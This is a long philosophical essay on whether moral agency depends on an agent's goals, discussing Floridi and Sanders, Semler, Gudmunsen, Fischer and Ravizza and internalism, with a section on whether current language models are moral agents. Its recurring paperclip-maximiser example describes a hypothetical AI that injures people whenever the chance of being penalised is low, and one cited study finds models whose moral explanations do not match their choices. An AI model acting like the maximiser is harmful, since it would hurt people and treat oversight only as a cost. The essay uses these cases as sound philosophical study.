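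They think only the responsibility objection has real strength, and they concede a lot to it, agreeing that it would be ridiculous to scold a phone app. They reply by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for an effect if it is the source of that effect and the effect is morally good or evil. To be *responsible*, it must also have the right intentional states. This sense of "accountable" is much weaker than the usual one of having to answer to others.

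Floridi and Sanders give three examples of accountability without responsibility. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible for what they do. Rescue dogs save lives, although the search is a game to them. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother, although he had tried his best to avoid both.

Oedipus's case doesn't show that something can be a moral agent if it can *never* be responsible for anything. He was an adult who could be responsible for things but was not responsible for these acts, much like Kanav, who stole the dog under coercion. The children are better evidence, since, as Semler also argues, they can do wrong without being fully responsible. But parents correct children partly so that they will become responsible, and nobody corrects a spam filter for that reason. The dog is the closest match to the machine, but few people would call a dog a moral agent.

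### Does the definition admit too much?

The definition correctly includes ordinary adults and knowing torturers, whom nearly everyone accepts as moral agents. It also includes several disputed cases, such as the sincere fanatic, the corporation and the paperclip maximiser. But it gets two of the three cases that nearly everyone excludes wrong. It excludes an ordinary thermostat, which only responds to its surroundings, but includes dogs and, it seems, infants, who learn from experience and can cause distress.

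Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), thinks that a moral agent must also intend to act. On the account of action that Johnson uses, an agent's mental states, including an intention to act, cause outward behavior that affects a patient who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that computers can plausibly meet every condition in this account except having the mental states. To show why intention matters, Johnson describes John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary and can both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. The difference is that John formed an intention to act, which Johnson traces to John's freedom.

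This requirement would exclude many of the systems that Floridi and Sanders count as moral agents, and it doesn't mention good goals. John would need an intention to act in order to rescue Mary, just as he needs one to shoot her. So a definition can be much stricter than theirs and still be value-neutral. Johnson's conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own is harder to accept. Johnson argues that we have no way of knowing whether their non-determinism is like the human kind, which is a reason to doubt that they can be moral agents but not to rule it out.

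Johnson also objects to any level of abstraction that hides the people behind a machine. Suppose a landmine kills a child many years after a battle. We can't explain why it was in the field, or why it exploded, without mentioning its designer and the soldiers who laid it. Johnson says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns to do this more efficiently, because it learns in the way its designer programmed it to. For Johnson, the landmine and the program are both moral entities: they matter morally and are part of what people do with them, but neither is a moral agent on its own.

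Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, also compare what a user sees with what a designer sees. They argue that if a program is controlled by a table it can't modify, the designer can see that it isn't a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the program can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, they argue, the designer still has a strong responsibility for it. This claim about designers is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the program is also a moral agent. If I talk a friend into committing a murder, I am responsible for it, and my friend is still a moral agent.

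Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri find a gap in Floridi and Sanders's reasoning, which seems to go from "this system is a moral agent at some level of abstraction" to "this system really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker doesn't change what the car is. Floridi and Sanders would presumably answer that nothing is an agent except at some level, so there is no further fact about whether the car is really one. They would then have to explain why one level is the right one for morality. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri credit this objection to Johnson and Miller (2008). *Un-making artificial moral agents* argues that morality already operates at a particular level, with its own concepts, and that we can't stretch those concepts by moving to another level.

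Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also consider the defence that critics of mindless morality just assume that only minds like ours can be moral. They reply that the link between agency and mind comes from the concept of action. A system that screens job applicants may treat them unfairly, but it *behaves* rather than acts, because it has no beliefs or motives that could be its reasons. I doubt that this would persuade Floridi and Sanders, who are proposing to revise the concept. It would be better to ask whether we gain anything from the revision.

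In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. Ethical-impact agents are machines whose use has ethical consequences, and Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* gives the example of a knife, which can prepare food or kill someone. Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design, like autopilots, cash machines and the blunt plastic knives that come with airline food. Explicit ethical agents can represent ethical principles and reason about them, and full ethical agents can also make moral judgements and justify them. Floridi and Sanders's moral agents don't match any of these kinds. They exclude a knife because it can't adapt, even though it has an ethical impact. A spam filter that learns is a moral agent for them, although it has no ethical principles. Moor's second kind also isn't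 value-neutral. A landmine may be as carefully engineered as an autopilot, but it doesn't qualify, because its designers built it to do harm.

Separating accountability from responsibility answers one objection to the definition. Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment make sense only for conscious beings, which can feel pride and shame. Floridi and Sanders can agree, since they don't want to praise or punish software. But Himma also takes being a moral agent to *mean* being answerable for one's behaviour under moral standards, and they have to reject that definition.

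Very little follows from being a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. They suggest monitoring and modifying artificial agents that do evil, then disconnecting them from the network, and finally deleting them without a backup. These are sensible things to do with a harmful program, but we could do them without calling it a moral agent, just as we repair faulty brakes and destroy contaminated food. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering an artificial agent to building higher banks along a river to prevent a flood, and they don't think the river is a moral agent.

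Another benefit, they claim, is that we could stop searching for a guilty human every time software does harm. Large teams write software, it interacts with other software in ways nobody foresees, and sometimes no individual is to blame. This is a real problem, but we can admit that no person is to blame without treating the software as a moral agent instead.

Brey would keep responsibility in the definition of moral agency and use other terms for machines. A "moral factor" is anything that helps to bring about a moral outcome or influences moral behaviour, such as a speed bump. A "quasi-moral agent" is an artificial system that can make moral decisions but can't be fully responsible for them. Most software would be only a moral factor. Brey has a practical reason for these distinctions: we can reason with people about what they ought to do, whereas we can only build, redesign or remove a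 speed bump. Brey makes this point against philosophers who count all artefacts as moral agents, but it also counts against Floridi and Sanders' definition, which puts people we can reason with in the same class as spam filters.

It also does little to help us blame the cruel nurse. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, calling the nurse a moral agent means only that the nurse can affect patients, act without prompting and learn from experience, which is also true of thermostat A. To blame the nurse, we need to show that the nurse is responsible, which on their account also requires the right intentional states. We would then have to ask again whether a being with bad goals can have those states.

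## Which abilities does a moral agent need?

A spam filter can do good or harm, so most philosophers also ask what a being can do with moral reasons before calling it a moral agent. Semler names four capacities a moral agent needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding morality. None of these is a goal, but a capacity can still depend on what a being wants. We can therefore apply the exchange test to each one by swapping the being's goals.

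### Acting intentionally

An intentional action has to come from the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a cruel nurse who pockets the keys to the medicine cabinet acts intentionally, because the nurse wants a patient to wait and believes that taking the keys will cause the delay.

Nearly any utility function can supply the desire. The clearest exception is a function that gives every outcome the same number. A being with this function has no preferences, so its beliefs give it no reason to do anything. A being that cared only about what happened before it existed would be in much the same position, because it couldn't change any of those events. If a moral agent must have desires it can act on, the definition isn't quite independent of goals. But it is still value-neutral, because the goals it rules out are neither good nor bad, and reversing them would still leave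 the being with no desire it could act on.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, adds a requirement that could make agency depend on an agent's values. At least some of what motivates an agent must also be a good reason for what it does. Otherwise, Gudmunsen thinks, we would be wrong to explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires at all. For example, if Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wants to stay dry and wrongly believes it will rain, her belief and desire motivate her, but she has no good reason to take it. Gudmunsen also says that a goal is itself a reason to change the environment, and counts robot vacuum cleaners as agents. By that standard, a paperclip maximiser has a good reason to buy steel, though it might have no good reasons at all if they had to be independent of its goals.

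### Having moral concepts

Semler excludes toddlers from moral agency because they can act but don't yet have concepts like moral wrongness. Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately. A child who says "naughty" only about drawing on walls doesn't have the concept yet. Having a concept may also require being able to recombine it with others. For example, a nurse who can think that the doctor was unfair to the patient should also be able to think that the patient was unfair to the doctor.

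Bad goals don't prevent an agent from understanding moral concepts. A torturer has to know what pain is and what makes it worse, and someone who enjoys humiliating people needs to understand dignity fairly well. The paperclip maximiser has less use for such concepts, but it might need them to predict which of its plans people will resist.

A utility function can give a being a reason to get rid of a concept, though. If the maximiser worked out that erasing everything it knew about fairness and harm would let it run another factory, it would do so, and it would then no longer be a moral agent. Gudmunsen describes moral agency as a resilient status that a being can still lose, for example through dementia or brain damage. The maximiser would have inflicted this loss on itself. The definition still doesn't depend on goals, because the maximiser remains a moral agent until its abilities change.

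### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides this capacity into three parts. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, where nobody would get hurt. He is *sensitive* to moral considerations if he identifies the injury as morally relevant. He *recognises* a moral reason if he sees that the injury counts against taking the short path. He has *control* if he can change his decision accordingly. A person can have one of these without another. Someone might know that causing pain is wrong but fail to notice when people are in pain because they are bad at reading faces.

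The cruel nurse is sensitive, since the nurse looks for pain and finds it. The nurse can also recognise that a patient's pain is a moral reason not to make them wait, and might lie in the notes for that reason. Semler describes recognition as awareness that a reason has weight in moral evaluation. An agent can have this awareness without giving the reason weight in its own plans.

Control is harder to separate from goals. Semler says that an agent with control would act differently if different reasons were salient. For example, someone dividing money between two people would divide it differently after learning that one had stolen from the other. But whether the new information changes the decision depends partly on what the person dividing the money wants.

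Suppose the short path saves Aleks between 1 and 60 minutes, depending on the day, and that saving an hour would never justify injuring someone. Let *t* be the number of minutes he walks, *n* the number of people he injures, and *w* the weight he gives to an injury. His utility function is

*u* = −*t* − *wn*

He takes the long path whenever *w* exceeds the number of minutes the short path would save. Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, distinguishes degrees of responsiveness that we can apply to this choice. A strongly responsive person recognises and acts on a sufficient reason every time, a moderately responsive person does so regularly, and a weakly responsive person would do so in at least one situation.

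| Weight *w* on an injury | When Aleks takes the long path | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Every day | Strong |
| 40 | When the short path saves less than 40 minutes | Moderate |
| 2 | When the short path saves only 1 minute | Weak |
| 0 | Never | None |
| −10 | Never, and he would walk almost 10 minutes further to injure someone | None |

In every row, Aleks can see the bystander and knows that the injury counts against the short path. Only *w* differs. If control means that he would regularly take the long path with the goals he has, then he has control only in the first two rows. The definition would then require a moral agent to care about other people to some minimum degree, so it wouldn't be value-neutral.

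Brink argues that responsibility depends on having the relevant capacities, not on using them, because otherwise every wrongdoer would have an excuse. But he measures responsiveness by what a person *would* do, and leaves open whether a capacity explains the facts about what the person would do or consists in them. If it consists in them, and we keep the person's goals fixed when we ask what they would do, then bad enough goals become an excuse, which is a result Brink doesn't want.

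Brink's examples of people who lack control suggest a better test. A person with agoraphobia might be able to leave the house only under threat of death, and it would be unfair to blame them for not going out to prevent a minor theft. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an explosion that shot an iron bar through his skull. He had been known for his strong will, but after the accident he had great difficulty doing what he judged he should do. In both cases, something interferes between the person's judgement and their behaviour. Nothing interferes in this way when the cruel nurse decides to make a patient wait and then does so.

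So we could change *w* and keep everything else about Aleks the same. If he cared enough about the bystander, he would take the long path in all five rows. Gage might not, even if he cared a great deal. On this reading, control is part of *c*, and the requirement is fully independent of goals.

But "he would if he cared" may not mean that he *can*. A sleeping person would answer the phone if they were awake, but they can't answer it while they're asleep. If Aleks has a *w* of 0 and no way of changing it, perhaps he can't take the long path for the bystander's sake either. Human motives are mixed and changeable, so we rarely have to face this question about people. A being with a fixed utility function that gives injuries no weight would never avoid injuring someone for that person's sake. It would fail even the easier test of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires a person to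 recognize reasons regularly but to act on them in at least one possible situation.

One reply is that sleep takes away abilities needed to answer the phone, whereas indifference takes away none of Aleks's abilities. He can plan a route around the bystander and follow it, and he would if it were quicker. This seems a good reason to keep *w* out of the definition, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that acting for a moral reason is a further ability that a being which cannot care lacks.

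### Wallace's powers and Gudmunsen's wily agent

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gives a shorter list. Williams (2017) explains in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment* that Wallace thinks it is fair to hold people responsible if they have "the rational power to grasp and apply moral reasons" and can use those reasons to control their behaviour. Grasping reasons covers roughly what Semler calls moral concepts, recognition and understanding. Applying them requires sensitivity to the situation, and both lists require control.

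Wallace separates excuses from exemptions. We excuse someone who drops a valuable vase to stop a fainting man from hitting his head on the fireplace, because they didn't mean to do anything wrong. We exempt someone who lacks rational control. A kleptomaniac is exempt because stealing is a compulsion, but someone who breaks a promise for personal gain is not. Only exemptions matter for defining moral agency, and a person isn't exempt just because they want the wrong things.

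But Wallace admits that he largely takes the idea of a general rational power for granted. In Williams's summary, we can say that adults have this power as long as they regularly act well. Acting well is good evidence of the power, but making it part of the definition would rule out anyone who never acts well, even if they could. Williams also doubts that moral ability is much like muscular strength, since bad people don't merely have to try harder. This fits the cruel nurse, who could easily bring the painkillers.

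Gudmunsen sets two conditions for moral agency, which apply to people and artificial systems alike. A moral agent must have the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons and the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions. "Adequately" means across about the same range of reasons as a typical human being. Both conditions concern capacities because of cases like Prometheus, who is still a moral agent although he is chained to a rock and can't do anything. Gudmunsen also imagines a wily agent that is perfectly able to respond to moral reasons but always refuses to, and which should still count as a moral agent.

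The example of the wily agent is a good argument against requiring moral agents to use their abilities. It is less helpful with a being that can't care, whose *w* is fixed at 0. Saying that the wily agent *refuses* suggests that it could have agreed, and people dispute whether a being that can't care could do so.

### Understanding why something is wrong

A person could follow a moral rulebook, weigh each reason as instructed, and still have no idea why the rules are what they are. Semler therefore also requires moral understanding, and uses Alison Hills's list of six abilities to say what it involves. Take the fact that falsifying a patient's notes is wrong, and suppose the reason is that the next nurse relies on the notes to treat the patient safely. According to Hills, someone who understands this can:

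- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain why it is wrong in their own words;
- conclude that it is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that the next nurse relies on the notes;
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, such as that mislabelling a bottle is wrong because patients rely on the label;
- give the right reason when told that falsifying the notes is wrong;
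- give the right reason in the similar case, when told that mislabelling the bottle is wrong.

These abilities don't require good goals. The cruel nurse could have all six and use the fourth to think of new ways to hurt people. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues against Hills that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. But a cruel person can also know right from wrong, and may have a lot of experience of being hurt.

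A sincere fanatic who thinks a massacre is right is a harder case, because nobody can understand why something is true if it isn't. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) shows that someone who reaches the wrong conclusion can still have partial understanding. In his example, Anna, a journalist about to travel to a war zone, weighs the wrongness of lying to her parents against the sleepless nights the truth would cause them, and wrongly decides to lie. She understands her situation fairly well, because both considerations matter and she treats them as reasons. Some fanatics may have the same partial understanding. Others may give their victims' suffering no weight, and then we need to know whether they are unable to see it as a reason or have stopped caring.

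Dishaw also describes a kind of understanding that might limit a being's goals. A hedge fund manager buys the rights to a medicine and raises the price. He can explain that this is wrong because he couldn't justify it to the people who can no longer afford the medicine. But he doesn't treat the wrongness as a reason not to raise the price, and believes he should do whatever makes the most money. Dishaw thinks the manager fails to understand how the wrongness bears on what he should do. A weak-willed manager, who concludes he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway, has this understanding and lacks only the right motivation.

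Dishaw doesn't propose this further understanding as a condition of moral agency, and describes people like the first manager as moral agents whose understanding is deficient. If it were a condition, the first manager wouldn't be a moral agent, and perhaps neither would any being that only ever asks what serves its goals. Hills's six abilities seem to be enough to make the first manager blameworthy.

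### Does caring have to be felt?

Semler argues that a being could have all four capacities without being conscious, that is, even if there is nothing it is like to be that being. Semler also argues that wanting something need not involve a feeling, because on the widely held Humean account a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and someone can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. Some theories connect desire with pleasure, but if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure and the desire are two different things.

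In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) takes the opposite view. Her moral zombies behave just like us but feel nothing. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie, which has never felt pain, moves *for that reason*. She compares the zombie to a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping. We would help because the person's arms are tired, whereas the robot only follows an instruction. In her view, a being must feel to value anything, and must value something to act for moral reasons. An algorithm's "values" would be at most a list of items with numbers for their importance.

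That list is very close to a utility function. If Véliz is right, two beings could have the same utility function and only one of them would care about anything. Whether a being can feel would therefore be a fact about *c*, and her requirement would exclude an unfeeling machine whether it was kind or cruel. The requirement doesn't demand kindness, since a sadist has feelings too. It would demand kindness only if a moral agent had to feel something *for other people*. Véliz comes close to saying this when she writes that a reason is something we care about because we understand its moral significance.

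Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation, but doesn't know what being harmed feels like. Semler sees no clear reason why this missing feeling should stop us from holding it responsible, but admits that the argument is speculative, since there are no known beings that understand morality without being conscious. Still, it does seem possible to want something and act on it without a feeling each time. It is harder to say whether a being that had never felt anything could want things in the sense that matters for blame.

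### Infants, dogs and corporations

Infants lack moral concepts, so even a baby that loved everyone would not be a moral agent.

Dogs are a harder case, because a dog that lies down next to a crying child may be responding to the child's distress. The philosopher Mark Rowlands distinguishes moral *subjects*, which are sometimes moved to act by moral reasons, from moral *agents*, which are also responsible for what they do and open to praise and blame. On this view, the dog could be a moral subject without being a moral agent. It would then meet the half of Semler's working definition about acting for moral reasons, but not the half about responsibility.

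Gudmunsen's account also allows a person who can't speak, and has no concepts for their reasons, to respond to moral reasons through sympathy alone. A dog would then fail to be a moral agent because it can respond to too few moral reasons, or because it can't be responsible for enough of what it does. On Semler's account, it already fails because it lacks moral concepts. On both accounts, it makes no difference whether the dog is gentle or fierce.

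Corporations can come much closer. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose account Gudmunsen adapts, require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A drug company has safety reports and sales targets, and its committees turn them into decisions. For responsibility, List requires the capacity to make judgements about right and wrong, enough information, and control over one's actions. A company could meet these conditions if its board can discuss whether selling a drug is wrong, read the reports on its side effects, and withdraw it. Semler leaves open whether corporations are moral agents, but thinks a lack of consciousness wouldn't disqualify them.

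The problem about control comes up again here. Suppose a drug company's charter forbids the board to consider anything except profit. The directors can understand a report that its drug is killing people, but the company has no procedure for acting on the report unless the deaths reduce profits. It is hard to say whether the company has a bad goal or lacks an ability, because the charter sets both its goals and how it makes decisions, which makes *c* and *u* hard to separate. If the board can amend the charter, the company has a way to respond and fails to use it. If nobody can, the company is more like Aleks with a *w* fixed at 0.

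### Are current language models candidates?

In January 2025, Semler argued that existing AI systems had only minimal moral competence and that they couldn't act intentionally because they lacked mental states. Language models have since become much more capable, but whether they have mental states doesn't depend only on how well they perform.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't be morally responsible. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the reading means something to us but nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks a model's output is like a thermometer's reading. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and draws one at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, but Keshet denies that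 this amounts to choosing. The same is true of Menace's random draws.

However, Keshet's description of training is out of date. He writes that models learn to predict human text and don't sample outputs during training, but developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding some of the outputs the models sample. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, replies more generally that critics confuse what developers train a model to do with how the model does it. If the best way to predict text is to build an internal model of the world, the resulting system may think. Sekatskaya is a functionalist, so she defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. She classes current reasoning models as "emergent agents" that are weakly responsive to reasons. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, similarly argues that agents built on language models have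 free will in a functional sense. Better test scores won't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether functioning like a mind is enough.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides more direct evidence about sensitivity to moral reasons. It used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should mention. Three leading models of the time wrote free-form answers to 100 of the dilemmas and scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 against these checklists. When the models instead wrote their own checklists, as the philosophers had, they captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed. This suggests that the models can identify far more moral considerations than their answers include. But four much smaller models captured 81.2% to 86.2%, so the checklist-writing task may mostly measure how many relevant points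 a model can list.

Picking out the morally relevant facts from a mass of detail may be harder. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that language models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard moral scenarios, but argues that these scenarios make the task too easy by highlighting the relevant facts in advance. The cruel nurse can notice that a patient is in pain without having it pointed out.

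Good answers also don't prove understanding. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Hills's list partly guards against mistaking such imitation for competence, because two of the six abilities involve cases that are similar but not identical. It does so less well when a system has read an enormous number of similar cases.

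*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence in a strong sense, which requires being capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. The last requirement could mean only that a moral agent must be able to feel concern, in which case the cruel nurse may still qualify. But if a moral agent must actually be concerned, the nurse doesn't qualify, and a test meant for machines would also excuse cruel people.

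Gudmunsen excludes most artificial systems for a different reason, arguing that their designers' influence usually prevents them from being autonomous. The argument depends on where a system's goals came from, not on what they are, so it applies equally to a machine designed to be kind and one designed to be cruel.

Control is difficult to test in language models too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated 13 models' explanations of their answers to moral dilemmas by stage of moral development, with appeals to principle at the higher stages. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. A person who did this might be a hypocrite who knows what is right and doesn't care. A model might do it because its explanation has no influence on its choice, which would be a failure of control more like Gage's.

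## Can a moral agent know what is right and not care?

A person could explain correctly why an action is wrong and then do it anyway, without any compulsion or brain injury, because its being wrong makes no difference to what they want. The paperclip maximiser is the simplest example. Suppose it has to choose between option A, which makes 10 paperclips and injures one person, and option B, which makes 9 paperclips and injures nobody. Its utility function is

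*u* = clips − *w* × injuries

Here *w* is the number of paperclips it would give up to prevent one injury. A court may also fine it some paperclips for each injury.

| Weight *w* | Fine per injury | Utility of A | Utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 | 9 | A |
| 2 | None | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 | B |
| 0 | 3 clips | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 | B |

The first and third rows describe the same agent. It chooses A when there is no fine for injuring someone and B when the fine is 3 clips, so it can evidently foresee the injury and plan around it. But the injury itself never affects the choice, so without the fine it would choose A even if A injured a million people.

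The agents in the second and third rows both choose B, so we can't tell from this choice alone which of them cares about the injury. If *f* is the fine, the utility of A is 10 − (*w* + *f*), so the choice depends only on the sum of *w* and *f*. The agents behave differently when the fine is uncertain. If the court catches the agent with probability *p*, the indifferent agent's expected utility for A is 10 − 3*p*. This is more than 9 when *p* is below 1/3, so the indifferent agent will then injure someone, whereas the agent with a *w* of 2 never will. The cruel nurse similarly lies in the notes to reduce the chance of being caught.

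Given its goals, the indifferent agent will never avoid injuring someone for that person's sake. Whether it is able to do so depends on what we mean by "able".

### Does reacting to a fine count?

The best-known account of this ability is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require the mechanism that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, to be moderately responsive to reasons. This involves receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them.

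Moral responsibility requires more than a mechanism that would recognise and act on a reason in a single possible situation. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses a shoplifter who meets this weak condition but doesn't seem responsible on that basis. Such a shoplifter might, for example, see a reason not to steal, and refrain, only if the price ended in a seven. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". They solve it by requiring a regular and understandable pattern of receptivity, but they still think reactivity in one possible situation is enough.

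The maximiser would fail even this easy test if it had to react to a *moral* reason. But Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, point out that Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to recognise at least some moral reasons, while the reasons it reacts to need not be moral. The maximiser knows that the injury counts morally against option A, and it reacts to the fine, so it seems to pass.

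Fischer and Ravizza defend this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that an agent that can act on one good reason to do otherwise can act on any. The legal theorist Stephen Morse similarly argues that an addict's cravings aren't irresistible, because the addict would resist them with a gun to their head. Kant gives an older version, asking whether a man who says he can't control his lust would control it if there were a gallows outside the house to hang him on immediately afterwards.

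Brink and Nelkin give two good objections. The first is that if anyone who can react to one reason can react to any, receptivity might work the same way, and then anyone who recognised one moral reason could recognise them all. Fischer and Ravizza don't accept this. The second is that some people can react only in extreme situations. The philosopher Alfred Mele gives the example of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it were on fire but not for his daughter's wedding.

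The maximiser isn't much like this man. Any fine above 1 clip would change its choice, so little prevents it from choosing option B. Its response to the fine is good evidence that it can avoid injuring people, but much weaker evidence that it can avoid injuring them *because injuries matter*, since it would respond the same way to a fine for painting the factory green.

Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, uses psychopathy to argue that receptivity and reactivity to reasons each depend on at least two separate systems. If so, an agent could react normally to penalties without reacting to moral reasons at all. We would then have to test its reaction to moral reasons directly.

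### Would it care if it had other goals?

We could instead ask, as we did with Aleks, whether the maximiser would respond to the injury if it cared about injuries. With any *w* above 1, it would choose B without a fine. In general, a being with characteristics *c* meets this condition if it would act on the reason under some utility function *u*′, so its actual goals don't matter.

The condition still excludes an ordinary thermostat. A thermostat can't represent an injury, so no temperature setting would make it avoid injuring people.

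But the condition may be too strict on people with phobias and compulsions. We could describe the agoraphobic man's fear as a very low utility for being outdoors. If he had a different utility function, he would go to the wedding, so he would count as able to go, and we could blame him for staying at home.

The obvious fix is to treat his fear as part of *c*, because it stops him from doing what he may well judge he ought to do, much as Gage's injury did. Brink and Nelkin count severe depression as another such obstacle. The maximiser, by contrast, faces no obstacle to doing what it judges best.

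We then need a way to tell a goal from an obstacle, and Mele's work on irresistible desires suggests one. He distinguishes conquering a desire, by resisting it, from circumventing it, by making it hard to act on. An alcoholic who pours away the liquor and stops meeting old drinking partners is circumventing a craving. People do this to desires they would rather not have. The maximiser doesn't want to be less interested in paperclips and wouldn't take such steps, which suggests that making paperclips is its goal and not a compulsion. The test is imperfect, because an addict who has given up hope may not take such steps either.

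But like Aleks with a *w* fixed at 0, the maximiser may have no way of getting those other goals.

### Could it change its own goals?

Brink and Nelkin contrast responsible agents with animals and small children, which also act intentionally. Small children deliberate mostly about how to achieve fixed aims. A responsible agent can step back from its desires, evaluate them, and act for good reasons. If we take this to mean that a moral agent must be able to revise its most basic goals, the maximiser belongs with small children, however intelligent it is.

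A designer could build an artificial agent that, unlike the maximiser, starts with a set of values, learns to reason, and lets its conclusions change those values as well as its plans. People do something like this. A person who stops believing in God, for example, may stop valuing prayer. Suppose a more flexible maximiser starts with a *w* of 0, learns what injuries do to people's lives, and ends up with a *w* of 2. It then chooses B without a fine. This is a much clearer case of responding to a moral reason than paying attention to a court is.

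But the agent wouldn't raise *w* if it used its current utility function to decide what to value, because caring about people would mean making fewer paperclips. Over a thousand choices like this one, it makes 10,000 paperclips with a *w* of 0 and only 9,000 with a *w* of 2. An agent that can really revise its goals needs a process for changing them that doesn't simply serve the goals it already has. We can count this process as part of *c*, and an agent that has it could start out with nearly any utility function.

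The ability to revise goals isn't enough by itself for moral agency, since the same process might lower *w* from 2 to 0, or replace an interest in paperclips with one in staples. If we require the process to lead to good goals, every moral agent will eventually become good, and a person who thought hard and remained cruel wouldn't count as a moral agent. A more reasonable requirement is only that moral reasons can influence the process. This again makes moral agency depend on an ability that an agent might never use, and we would need a way to tell whether an agent has it.

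Requiring revisable goals also excludes people who should count as moral agents. Suppose a nurse cares so much about patients that no argument or experience could change this. The nurse understands why it is wrong to leave people in pain and always brings relief. If a moral agent must be able to revise its basic goals, this nurse isn't one, and we couldn't praise anything the nurse did. I find this hard to believe. If the nurse can be a moral agent despite having a fixed goal, it isn't clear why the maximiser's fixed indifference should disqualify it.

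Whether an agent's goals change is also partly a matter of description. We can describe the flexible maximiser as having one goal before it learned about injuries and another afterwards. But everything it does also fits a single, permanent utility function over whole histories, which ranks highest the ones in which it makes as many paperclips as possible until it learns about injuries and avoids injuring people from then on.

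Asking what an agent would do with other goals therefore seems the best of these ways to understand the ability, as long as we count fears and compulsions as part of *c*. But we have assumed that the maximiser knows it is wrong to injure people, and some philosophers deny that anyone could believe this without being at all motivated to avoid it.

### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who judges that an action is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. Motivational internalists think that making a moral judgement necessarily involves some motivation to act on it. Externalists think that the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a desire to do the right thing, which a person could lack.

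David Brink defended externalism in a 1989 book on moral realism. He argues that we can easily imagine an amoralist who admits that something is right and sincerely asks, "Why should I do it?" If internalism were true, this question would make no sense, because anyone who asked it would not have made a moral judgement.

Michael Smith defends a more moderate internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that someone who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational" (quoted in Zarpentine's critique of Smith). Such irrationality includes weakness of will, so someone too exhausted or depressed to care about anything is not a counterexample.

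Smith's main argument is that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. If you convince me that I ought to vote for the other party, I will normally become motivated to vote for it. An externalist has to explain this by saying that good people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thinks such a desire makes a fetish of morality, since a good person helps a friend out of concern for the friend. But it seems possible to have both motives. A person who can't decide whether to tell a dying friend the truth may care about the friend and also want, above all, to do the right thing.

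The strict form of internalism limits which utility functions a being with moral beliefs can have. To see how, we can split the weight *w* into two parts:

*w* = *m* + *k*

Here *m* is the weight the agent gives to an injury because it believes injuring people is wrong. The other part, *k*, is the weight it gives to an injury for any other reason. A sympathetic agent has a positive *k*, and a cruel one has a negative *k*. According to strict internalism, an agent that believes injuring people is wrong must have an *m* above 0. The maximiser has no sympathy or cruelty, so its *k* is 0. If its *w* is also 0, then its *m* must be 0, and on this view it doesn't really believe that injuring people is wrong.

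Strict internalism doesn't imply that everyone who knows right from wrong is good. With an *m* of 0.5 and a *k* of 0, option A is worth 9.5 and option B is worth 9, so the agent injures someone and feels slightly guilty. With an *m* of 1 and a *k* of −5, *w* is −4 and A is worth 14. This agent enjoys hurting people far more than it minds doing wrong, and the cruel nurse could be like this.

It does rule out complete indifference, though. If a moral agent must have moral beliefs, and having them requires an *m* above 0, then it must be at least slightly motivated to avoid doing wrong. The definition is still weakly independent of goals, because the cruel nurse can meet it. But it isn't value-neutral, because an agent attracted to actions *because* they were wrong could never meet it.

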